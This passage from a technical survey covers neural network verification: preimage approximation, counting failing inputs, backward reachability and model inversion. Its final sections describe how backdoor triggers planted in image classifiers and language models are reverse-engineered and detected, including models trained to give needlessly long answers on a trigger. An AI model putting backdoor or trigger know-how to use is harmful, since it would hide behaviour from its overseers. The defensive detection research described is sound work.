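On the small VCAS aircraft networks, the 2023 version covered about 91% of the "clear of conflict" preimage with an average of 12 polytopes, compared with 131 for the exact method. It took 11.3 seconds, 564 times faster than the exact method. An auditor looking for encounters in which this advice is dangerous would want an over-approximation, because the missing 9% could contain some of those encounters. The later version produced an over-approximation in about a second, using a single polytope 4% larger than the true set. Other advisories can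 be harder, and for one of them, one network needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

In the parking example, INVPROP was faster than PREMAP and gave slightly tighter over-approximations. PREMAP did better on an eight-input controller for a simulated lunar lander. Its over-approximation had 1.25 times the estimated true volume after 50 seconds, while INVPROP's had 1.38 times that volume after 358 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses where to split, and suggest combining that method with INVPROP's tightening.

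### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

Splitting on an input narrows the domain directly and can settle several neurons at once, while splitting on a neuron always settles that neuron, so its exact function can replace its two bounding lines in each half.

In the two-region network, the first neuron switches at x = 1. Above 1, the output is exactly x − 1, so the failure region from 7 to 10 is also exact. Below 1, the second neuron is still undecided, and the over-approximation runs from −10 to −6.33. Splitting on the second neuron as well would make this region exact too. Splitting every undecided neuron in a ReLU network reproduces the exact method, with its exponential number of pieces. PREMAP avoids this only if a small number of well-chosen splits gives enough coverage.

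Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on three controllers, with a target of 75% coverage:

| Controller | Splits on inputs | Splits on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart, 4 inputs | 3 polytopes, 4.2 seconds | 106 polytopes, 12.6 seconds |
| Lunar lander, 8 inputs | 36 polytopes, 35.1 seconds | 134 polytopes, 14.2 seconds |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation, 8 inputs | 2 polytopes, 3.6 seconds | 226 polytopes, 34.9 seconds |

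Input splits always gave fewer polytopes, but they took longer for the lunar lander because PREMAP tries a split on every input before choosing one. Image classifiers need splits on neurons because input splits are impractical for images. Halving each of 784 pixel ranges would give 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, and even comparing the possible first splits can exceed the memory of a graphics processor.

Even with those splits, the polytopes can miss much of the set. In the 2023 tests on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues let the pixels in a square patch take any value and kept the rest of the image fixed. For a 3×3 patch in the centre, one polytope covered the whole set of correctly classified images. For a 4×4 patch, 678 polytopes covered only 38% of the set.

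### PREMAP2 on image patches

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Its version, PREMAP2, chooses which neurons to split mainly by how much their straight-line approximations loosen the bounds. It also carries the consequences of each split back to earlier layers and to the input.

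The two-region network shows why this helps. If the first neuron is off, x must be below 1, so the number entering the second neuron lies between −2 and 9, which puts the edge of the over-approximation at −6.33. If the algorithm kept the old range of −11 to 9, the edge would be at −3.33. In the image tests, however, the better choice of neurons mattered most, and updating the range made only a small difference because the extra computation offset part of the gain.

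The main tests used traffic signs of 32×32 pixels, with rectangular patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels at random positions. A 6×6 patch has 108 free numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. The output set was the correct sign, so every patch inside an under-approximation is harmless. Each run had ten minutes to reach 90% coverage:

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | PREMAP2, harder cases only |
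|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% completed | 85% completed | 79% completed |
| Convolutional | 36% completed | 70% completed | 68% completed |

The harder cases are those that at least one of the compared methods could not finish without splitting. PREMAP2 still failed to reach the target in 30% of all convolutional cases. The first layer of the convolutional network alone has 28,800 neurons, compared with 300 in the fully connected network. Patches near the centre, where the sign is, also tend to take longer.

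Over-approximations met the target of at most 1.1 times the true volume in 94% of cases for both networks, but many were trivial. Most patches leave the sign correctly classified, so the whole domain is often already a close enough over-approximation.

Coverage of 90% is less informative for an auditor interested in the failures. Suppose 99% of all possible patches are harmless. An under-approximation that covers 90% of the harmless patches leaves 10.9% of the domain unproved, although only 1% of the domain fails. The unproved remainder contains all the failures but is almost 11 times as large as the set of failures.

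PREMAP2 also missed its 75% target on the aircraft controller, covering only 46.5% of the preimage after ten minutes of splitting on neurons. The original PREMAP reached 75% on the same domain in about three minutes by splitting on inputs, so the kind of split probably explains the failure. Björklund and colleagues leave larger convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

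### Proved regions and estimated volumes

Linear relaxation proves that every point in a returned under-approximation belongs to the preimage. The coverage figures are estimates, because computing the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation. PREMAP instead samples points and counts how many fall in the preimage and how many fall in the polytopes. A bad sample can make the algorithm split in the wrong place or stop too early, but it can't put a harmless input into a region proved to fail.

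An estimated coverage of 100% does not prove that every input is covered. In one test on images of digits, with a small change allowed to every pixel, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the classification was always correct. In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes of correctly classified inputs with an estimated coverage of 100% of the domain. This does not prove that the classification is always correct, because a misclassified input could lie in a gap that no sampled point hit. If 2,000 random points all fall inside the polytopes, the uncovered part could still be up to about 0.15% of the domain, at 95% confidence.

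An auditor needs an exact volume to prove that at least 90% of a domain gives a certain output. When a sampled estimate reaches 90%, the 2023 algorithm calculates the exact volume to determine whether the true proportion does too. The algorithm printed in *PREMAP* relies on the estimate alone, so its result can be wrong if the sample doesn't reflect the true proportion.

PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals, which it computes by repeatedly resampling the points. With 2,000 points, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tests. It can also give more weight to inputs that are common in use, so the volume measures how often failures occur in practice. If most inputs in use fall in a small part of the domain, few of the points land there and the estimate becomes unreliable. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* accepts regions whose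 guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

### Working backward through time

A controller acts repeatedly, and an action that looks harmless may lead to a collision several steps later. Backward reachability starts from the collision and finds the earlier states that lead to it. The auditor treats one time step as a function that takes the current state, applies the controller and returns the next state. The preimage of the collision states under this function is the set of states one step before a collision. The preimage of that set contains the states two steps before, and so on.

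Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple vehicle with position p and velocity v. If the controller applies acceleration a, the next position is p + v + 0.5a and the next velocity is v + a. The unsafe states have a position between 4.5 and 5 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. Suppose the vehicle is at position 4 with velocity 1, and the controller brakes with a = −0.8. The next position is 4.6 and the next velocity is 0.2, so the state (4, 1) is one step before a collision.

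An over-approximation is the natural choice here because, if it doesn't overlap with the states in which the vehicle may start, none of those states leads to a collision after that number of steps. But errors can build up over the steps, as they do in forward analysis. INVPROP stacks copies of the one-step function and treats ten steps as a single network of 21 layers, so the condition on the final state can tighten the bounds at every earlier step.

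In a comparison going back up to ten steps, INVPROP's over-approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 17.9 seconds to compute. The one from ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, had 4,021 times the true volume and took 42.9 seconds. About a third of the volume INVPROP flagged consisted of states that don't lead to the collision, compared with more than 99.9% for ReBreach-LP. The true volume is an estimate from a million samples.

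INVPROP also did better on a simulated drone with six state variables. Its over-approximation was more than 250 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's and took about a third of the time to compute. The drone and the earlier example both have linear dynamics, so all the difficulty comes from the network.

Disturbances such as wind complicate the definition of a preimage, because one state can then have many possible successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a set from states that must reach it. Suppose the simple vehicle would arrive at position 4.4 in still air, and wind can shift it by up to 0.2 either way. It may then enter the unsafe range, but it won't necessarily do so.

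To prove that a system avoids a collision, an auditor needs an over-approximation, which contains every state that may lead to one. To prove that it reaches a goal, the auditor needs an under-approximation, which contains only states that must reach the goal, and checks that this set includes every possible starting state. Akinwande and colleagues compute both kinds of set for systems with nonlinear dynamics and combine them with forward analysis. They note that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because known techniques scale poorly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) covers both directions for controllers that carry memory from one step to the next.

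Sets of unsafe states can also help in training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* trains a network to certify which states are safe. Its training loop includes an approximate listing of the regions where the certificate is wrong, whereas gradient attacks, the usual source of counterexamples, find only individual points.

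## Can failing inputs be counted, or their regions listed with a known error?

An auditor can count the failing inputs of a small network exactly, but this can take hours even when the network has only five input variables. Random sampling can estimate the count in under a second. Sampling can also help list regions where, with high confidence, all but a small fraction of the inputs fail.

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues named the counting problem #DNN-Verification. Given a network, an input domain and an output set, the task is to count the inputs in the domain that the network maps into the output set. Dividing that count by the total number of inputs in the domain gives the violation rate. A continuous domain contains infinitely many points, so Marzari and colleagues count points on a fine grid instead.

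### Counting failures and finding one

Deciding whether a ReLU network has at least one failing input is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed failing input, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Counting the failing inputs is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are each easy to check.

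A count also shows whether any input fails, so counting is at least as hard as finding one failure. It is probably much harder, because there is no known quick way to check a count. A list of 8,951 failing inputs proves that there are at least 8,951, but to confirm the count, someone would still have to rule out any others.

Marzari and colleagues prove the result by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause contains up to three terms, at least one of which must be true, and each term is a variable or its negation. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so 1 − x is the negation of x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

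1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up these values over all n clauses, and an output of n counts as a failure. Each failing input corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, so counting the failures also counts the solutions. Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that counting the solutions of 3-SAT is #P-complete.

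Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no efficient deterministic algorithm can always estimate the number of failing inputs to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would return zero exactly when there are no failures, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any failing input exists.

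Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point is much easier, because it doesn't require distinguishing a tiny rate from zero. About 38,000 random inputs are enough for 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

### An exact count by splitting

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a box fails and whether any passes. If none fails, the box adds nothing to the count. If none passes, the algorithm counts every point in it. If some fail and some pass, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way.

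Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output, where any negative output is a failure. The input (1, 0), for instance, gives −5. With a grid spacing of 0.01, each input has 101 possible values, which makes 10,201 points. They count 8,951 failures, a violation rate of 87.7%. Three splits are enough to reproduce this total:

| First input | Second input | Grid points | Result |
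|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 51 × 101 = 5,151 | All fail |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 1 | 50 × 51 = 2,550 | All fail |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | All fail |
| 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | None fails |

Most networks need far more splits. If the border between passing and failing inputs runs diagonally, it cuts through boxes of every size, so the algorithm keeps halving them until they are as small as the grid spacing. Each added input multiplies the number of small boxes along the border. In tests on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, an exact count took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours with five.

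### CountingProVe: a lower bound from random halves

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, does an exact count in only a small part of the domain and scales it up. Each run has four steps:

1. Sample some failing inputs and find their median along one input dimension.
2. Split the domain at the median, toss a coin, and keep only one side.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
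4. Double the count once for each split, then reduce the result slightly by multiplying it by 2^(−β).

After t runs, the algorithm returns the lowest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

Each failing input has a 50% chance of surviving each split. After s splits, its chance of survival is 2^(−s), so doubling the count of survivors s times gives the right total on average, wherever the splits fall. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, a single run overestimates the violation rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest of t results is too high only if every run overestimates, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the bound is correct with at least 99.2% confidence.

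In the two-region network from the earlier sections, the failing inputs run from −10 to −7 and from 7 to 10. A split at 0 leaves 3 units of failing inputs on each side. Doubling gives 6 units out of 20, or 30%, and the final reduction lowers this to 29.6%. A bad split at 7.5 leaves 3.5 failing units on the left and 2.5 on the right. Doubling then gives 7 or 5, which still averages 6. The lowest of 350 runs would almost certainly use the 5 and return 24.7%, a looser but still correct bound.

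Running the same algorithm on the passing inputs gives a lower bound on their share, and subtracting that from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. For the networks with five inputs, CountingProVe returned ranges 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points wide in about two hours.

The main test used ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The lowest score marks the best advice. The tested rule is that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For one network, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01% after 246 minutes.

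Plain sampling does much better on the same network. In their later paper, Marzari and colleagues tested a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found a violation rate of 0.75%. The sampling error at 99% confidence is about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so there seems to be little reason to use it here.

### Proved limits on the violation rate

An auditor who wants certainty can use the linear bounds from the previous section. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the domain into boxes and tries to prove that each box contains only failing inputs or only passing ones. The total size of the boxes proved to fail is a lower bound on the violation rate. Adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. The algorithm keeps splitting undecided boxes, and both bounds are valid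 whenever it stops.

In the two-region network, using boxes 2.5 units wide bounds the violation rate between 25% and 50%. Halving the undecided boxes three times narrows the range to between 28.1% and 31.3%, which contains the true value of 30%. The method can also weight each box by how often its inputs occur in use, which gives a range for the actual probability of failure.

Boetius and colleagues tested it on three ACAS Xu networks, using the same rule about "clear of conflict". They compared it with an exact counter and with ε-ProVe, a sampling method described below:

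| Network | Proved range, 10 seconds | Proved range, 1 hour | Exact count | ε-ProVe upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 seconds) |
| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 seconds) |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 seconds) |

For two of the networks, the upper bound proved after ten seconds was already tighter than ε-ProVe's. In a larger comparison, Boetius and colleagues got a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

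The running time seems to depend more on the number of input variables than on the number of neurons. In another test, on census data, the method finished within 30 minutes for a network with seven input variables but ran for more than an hour with eight. Enlarging a four-variable network to as many as 10,000 neurons in one layer had little effect on the running time. But the larger networks may not have had more complicated borders between their two answers, so this may not hold for harder tasks.

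### How many samples certify a box?

A violation rate doesn't show where the failures are. ε-ProVe lists regions by splitting the domain into boxes and testing random samples from each one instead of using a verifier. It lists a box as failing if all its samples fail and as safe if they all pass. If the results are mixed, it halves the box, unless the box has already reached a minimum size ε.

The samples can miss exceptions, so the auditor needs to know how many there could be. The purity of a box is the fraction of its points that really belong to the preimage. Suppose the auditor requires a purity of at least R, and the true purity p is lower. The probability that n independent random samples all fail is pⁿ, which is less than Rⁿ. To keep the chance of accepting such a box below δ, it is enough that Rⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln R ≤ ln δ. Dividing by ln R, which is negative, reverses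 the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, the auditor needs 1,379 samples. If all of them fail, the auditor can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box fails. One passing sample is enough to reject the box.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. The number of samples, n, grows slowly with confidence and much faster with purity. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples n, but allowing one exception per million points instead of one per 200 raises n from 1,379 to about 6.9 million.

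The guarantee also doesn't specify where the exceptions are, and they may all lie together. With four inputs, a block that fills 0.5% of the box's volume can span 27% of each input's range.

The formula covers only one box. If an algorithm tests thousands of boxes, some bad ones may pass by chance. ε-ProVe allows for this by taking more samples from each box. To be 99.9% confident about as many as 10,000 boxes together, it needs about 3,250 samples per box, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

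On the ACAS Xu network with a violation rate of 0.75%, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes, which together fill 97.47% of the domain. The remaining 2.53% is more than three times the share that fails. The list is still useful for finding safe inputs, but a guard that blocked everything outside it would also block many safe inputs.

### RF-ProVe: boxes from many small trees

With thousands of boxes, a list is hard to read or use. RF-ProVe, the method introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, tries to cover the preimage with fewer. It works as follows:

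1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain and run the network on each to see whether its output is in the output set.
2. Grow many decision trees on random selections of these samples. Each tree divides the domain into boxes by splitting one input at a time, to a depth of five splits.
3. Keep the boxes that contain only samples from the preimage.
4. Draw 1,379 new samples from each of these boxes, unless it already contains that many, and discard the box if any sample falls outside the preimage.
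5. Estimate the coverage from 10,000 further samples, and stop adding boxes once it reaches the target.

The fourth step matters because a box with only a few samples can look pure by chance. For a simulated lunar lander, adding this step reduced the incorrect share of the returned volume from 3.5% to 0.3% and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

The paper compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which proves that every region it returns is correct. The coverage target was 90% for VCAS and for Dubinsrejoin, in which a controller steers an aircraft back into formation. It was 75% for the other two tasks.

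| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 regions, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 122 boxes, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 15 boxes, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 66 regions, 75.5%, 32 s | 72 boxes, 76.5%, 2 s | 22 boxes, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 97 regions, 75.1%, 85 s | 440 boxes, 76.5%, 12 s | 42 boxes, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002 regions, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929 boxes, 85.0%, 260 s | 136 boxes, 90.1%, 66 s |

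RF-ProVe's largest advantage was on Dubinsrejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target and ε-ProVe had memory problems. On the cart and pole and the lunar lander, ε-ProVe was faster but returned more boxes. At most 0.3% of the volume RF-ProVe returned was wrong, less than the 0.5% it allows.

The size of the advantage depends on the setting, since PREMAP needed only two polytopes in the easier test of the formation controller described earlier.

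### Does the coverage guarantee apply?

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* also gives a theorem about coverage. It imagines a grid with spacing ξ over the domain and assumes that the preimage consists of boxes at least k grid cells wide in every direction. If such a box doesn't line up with the grid, it may lose up to one cell at each end, so at least k − 2 of every k cells remain. With N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is

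((k − 2)/k)^N

With k = 10 and four inputs, the guarantee is 41%. With 100 inputs it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or practically nothing.

The theorem also requires at least n training samples in every grid cell inside the preimage, which takes more than n/ξ^N samples in total. A depth of five corresponds to a spacing of 1/32, so a network with four inputs would need more than 1.4 billion samples. Even with the coarsest grid the theorem allows, in which ξ is one third of the domain, four inputs would need more than 111,000. All four tasks in the comparison have at least four inputs, and RF-ProVe used 20,000 samples, so the theorem does not apply to any of the reported results.

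The coverage figures are instead estimated from the 10,000 test samples, which are good evidence when the output is common. If half the domain belongs to the preimage, about 5,000 samples land in it, and a coverage estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If only a thousandth of the domain belongs to the preimage, about ten samples land in it, and the estimate is very imprecise.

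Rare failures cause a more basic problem, because the trees can only learn from failures in the training samples. If one input in 100,000 fails, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 20,000 contains no failures, and RF-ProVe would then have no boxes to return. It therefore suits an auditor who wants to map a common failure, but it may miss a rare one completely.

The guarantee on purity also has two problems. RF-ProVe uses 1,379 samples per box however many boxes it tests, so unlike ε-ProVe, it doesn't correct for testing many boxes. The proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they never overlapped, but boxes from different trees can overlap. Two boxes that share most of their pure points but contain different exceptions can together have nearly twice the error of either one. An auditor could fix both problems by taking more samples and testing the combined set.

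### Regions as training data

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* tests whether whole regions of failures are more useful than single failures for repairing a network, here the safety certificate mentioned earlier. Every state that the certificate marks as safe must be safe now, and the next state must also be marked as safe. The paper compares two training methods, both of which retrain the network on violations and then run a formal verifier. The usual method finds violations by gradient search, while the new one samples them from regions listed with an approach based on RF-ProVe.

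On a simulated robot arm, the new method certified 69.9% of the safe states, compared with 49.0% for the gradient search. The average time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds, but each average covers only three runs. The standard deviation for the gradient search was 10,340 seconds, so one run must have taken more than five hours, while the other two averaged about 35 minutes at most. The new method averaged 29 minutes, so it may usually save little time. The larger certified region is stronger evidence for the new method, because the two percentages differ by much more than their spreads.

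There was no such gain on the cart and pole, with 45.0% certified compared with 45.9%, although training was about four times faster. The violations there have curved borders, which boxes fit poorly. On a pendulum and a simple vehicle, the certified regions grew by less than half a percentage point.

The regions seem to do more than spread the search over the whole domain. When the researchers replaced them with uniform random sampling on the robot arm, training produced no verified certificate within 5,000 rounds. With the regions, it took 2,129 rounds on average. However, these results give little evidence about larger networks, because the certificate networks in the main tests had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the one test of a larger size used two layers of 64 on the pendulum.

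Mistakes in the regions matter little in this use. The training program checks every sampled state before using it, so an impure region only wastes samples. A formal verifier then checks the finished certificate, and the safety claim depends on that proof.

### Proof or high confidence?

Boetius and colleagues argue that proved bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. The strongest reason is that a sampled box listed as safe may still contain failing inputs, up to one in 200 at a purity of 99.5%. If those inputs lie together, a controller could enter that part of the box and stay there, or an attacker could look for it. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% would not remove these failures.

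The case for sampling is that proofs can become too slow or leave too much undecided. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* argues that accepting a very small error makes it possible to describe preimages that provable methods can't handle, as in the formation task. A proof also can't correct a badly chosen output set, and that mistake could easily matter more than a 0.5% error in a box.

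Whether the auditor needs a proof or only high confidence depends on how the boxes will be used. If a guard blocks inputs in boxes listed as failing, an exception is a harmless input that gets blocked. High confidence is usually enough for this use, and for choosing training examples. If the guard instead lets through inputs in boxes listed as safe, an exception is a failure that it misses, so a proof is needed whenever a single failure could be catastrophic.

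Sampling can also be combined with proof. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use sampled points to build a decision tree, which gives them candidate boxes, and a verifier to prove each box safe or unsafe. A bad sample can lead to poor boxes but not a false result. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and add up the probabilities of the proved boxes to get a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe.

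On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method left boxes containing between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after at most six and a half minutes. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it left between 8% and 65% undecided, depending on the network and the safety rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the number of boxes still grows rapidly as inputs are added.

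## What does model inversion recover?

Model inversion constructs an input for a given output, and it can have two aims. A privacy researcher wants to recover the input somebody actually used, such as the hidden instructions behind a chatbot's reply. An auditor looking for failures only needs some input that makes the model give the unwanted output, even if nobody has ever used it.

Suppose the two-region network gave an output of 7. The input was either 8 or −8, and the output doesn't show which. A privacy researcher can only guess, while an auditor can use either answer and confirm it by running the network.

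### Gradient ascent with a prior

To invert a classifier, the usual method starts from a blank or random image and changes the pixels step by step, keeping the network's weights fixed. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives output y for input x, and let p(x) be the prior, which is higher for more plausible inputs. The method looks for the x that maximises

log p(y|x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals the log probability of x given y, apart from a constant. The input that maximizes the sum is therefore the most probable input for that output.

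Without the second term, the prior, the result often looks like noise. A simple prior penalises extreme pixel values or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A generative prior uses a model that produces images, and the search adjusts that model's inputs instead of the pixels. The results look more natural, but the search misses any failure triggered only by images the generator can't produce.

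The balance between the two terms affects whether the recovered input is a failure. In the two-region network, let the probability of an unwanted output be 1/(1 + e^(−k(f(x) − 6))), where k sets how sharply it rises around the threshold of 6. Let the prior be the normal distribution from earlier, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With k = 5, the sum of the two terms is highest at about 7.1 and −7.1, which are both failures. With k = 1, the prior has more influence and moves the maximum to about 3.8 and −3.8, where the output is only 2.8. The auditor therefore always needs to run the model on the result to check that it is a failure.

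Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, cite 1990 work on inverting networks by gradient descent. Model inversion became known as a privacy risk in 2015, when Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using only a person's name and access to the model. In the same year, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi published a method for feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from the activity in one of a network's layers instead of its final answer.

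### Many inputs share an output

Gradient ascent returns one input, but the preimage (the set of all inputs that produce the same output) may be enormous. Consider a ReLU classifier that takes 784 pixels and outputs ten class scores. Within one linear piece, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Ten scores can't determine 784 pixel values, so within that piece the image can change in at least 774 independent directions without changing any score.

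Some inputs that a network treats as the same seem completely different to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues showed this in 2023 with model metamers. They recorded a network's activity for a natural image or sound, then adjusted a different input until it produced nearly the same activity. People often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late stages of a network at all. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks also often failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't.

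An unrecognisable image can still be a real failure if the input domain includes such images. But the auditor learns little from it about which ordinary photographs would fail.

Text has similar cases. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) took sentences and their continuations, and used a gradient-guided search to find other prompts for the same continuations. The search returned strings of unrelated words that made the continuation more probable than the original text did. In one of the paper's four examples, the loss, which is lower when the continuation is more probable, fell from 11.2 to 7.2. Small changes to these prompts usually stop them from working.

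### Reconstructing a backdoor trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model so that a certain trigger in the input causes a chosen output. Researchers who plant a backdoor know the true trigger, so they can compare it with the one that inversion returns.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reconstruct triggers for image classifiers. They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose entries run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). Adding the trigger to an image x gives

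x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a suspected output y, they adjust m and Δ to minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is low when the classifier gives the answer y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, so the second term favours small triggers. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images change to the target class.

Almost any class has a trigger if the trigger can be large enough. For example, pasting a picture of a dog over the whole image will make the model classify it as a dog. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a class whose trigger is unusually small. They search for a trigger for every class and measure how far each trigger's size is from the median size. Dividing that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance gives an anomaly index. A class is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds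 2. If five classes need triggers of sizes 20, 90, 95, 100 and 105, the median size is 95 and the median distance is 5, so the smallest trigger has an index of 75/7.4, or about 10.

All six backdoored models tested had an index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would be flagged by chance, so a fixed threshold of 2 is probably too loose for a model with so many classes.

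The reconstructed triggers all worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they did not always match the planted ones:

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Same place in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | Yes |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | Yes |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 | No |
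| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 | No |

In the last two models, the attackers had designed the triggers to excite particular neurons. According to Wang and colleagues, this lets a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor, and the search found a smaller pattern than the one the attackers had used. A filter that blocked only the reconstructed pattern would miss the planted trigger. But both patterns strongly activated the same neurons, so Wang and colleagues based their filter on neuron activity instead of pixels.

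A working trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found an almost perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On one set of small photographs, the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss a real backdoor. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that some backdoors have no fixed pattern to find, such as those set off by the style of an image.

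### Triggers in language models

In a language model, the trigger is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

A search may also return ordinary words that suggest the output, such as "wonderful" for a positive film review rating, instead of the planted trigger. To avoid this, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes tokens that make the target response likely on their own and adds a penalty for weaker associations. It then ranks sequences of the remaining tokens and reports a backdoor if one response has much higher scores than the others. If the exclusion is too strict, it can remove part of the real trigger.

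Longer triggers separate the methods most clearly. In the tests of *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods found a one-token trigger in some settings, but did much worse than the new method, CSO, on a trigger of three tokens. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares CSO with a baseline called ML on models trained to give needlessly long answers when the trigger appears:

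| Planted trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Three tokens | 212 of 240 (88%) | 87 of 240 (36%) |
| Two tokens, a synonym trigger | 65 of 80 (81%) | 0 of 80 |

The figures in the table are totals across four models and, in the first two rows, two sets of documents. The paper describes them as numbers of runs, but the totals rise in step with trigger length, so they may count recovered tokens instead of complete triggers.

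An audit may not need to recover the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) removed tokens from a five-token trigger and measured how often the backdoor still worked. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token was enough about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could set off the backdoors it tested. These partial and alternative triggers count as errors when recovery is scored by exact match, though each would be enough to expose the backdoor.

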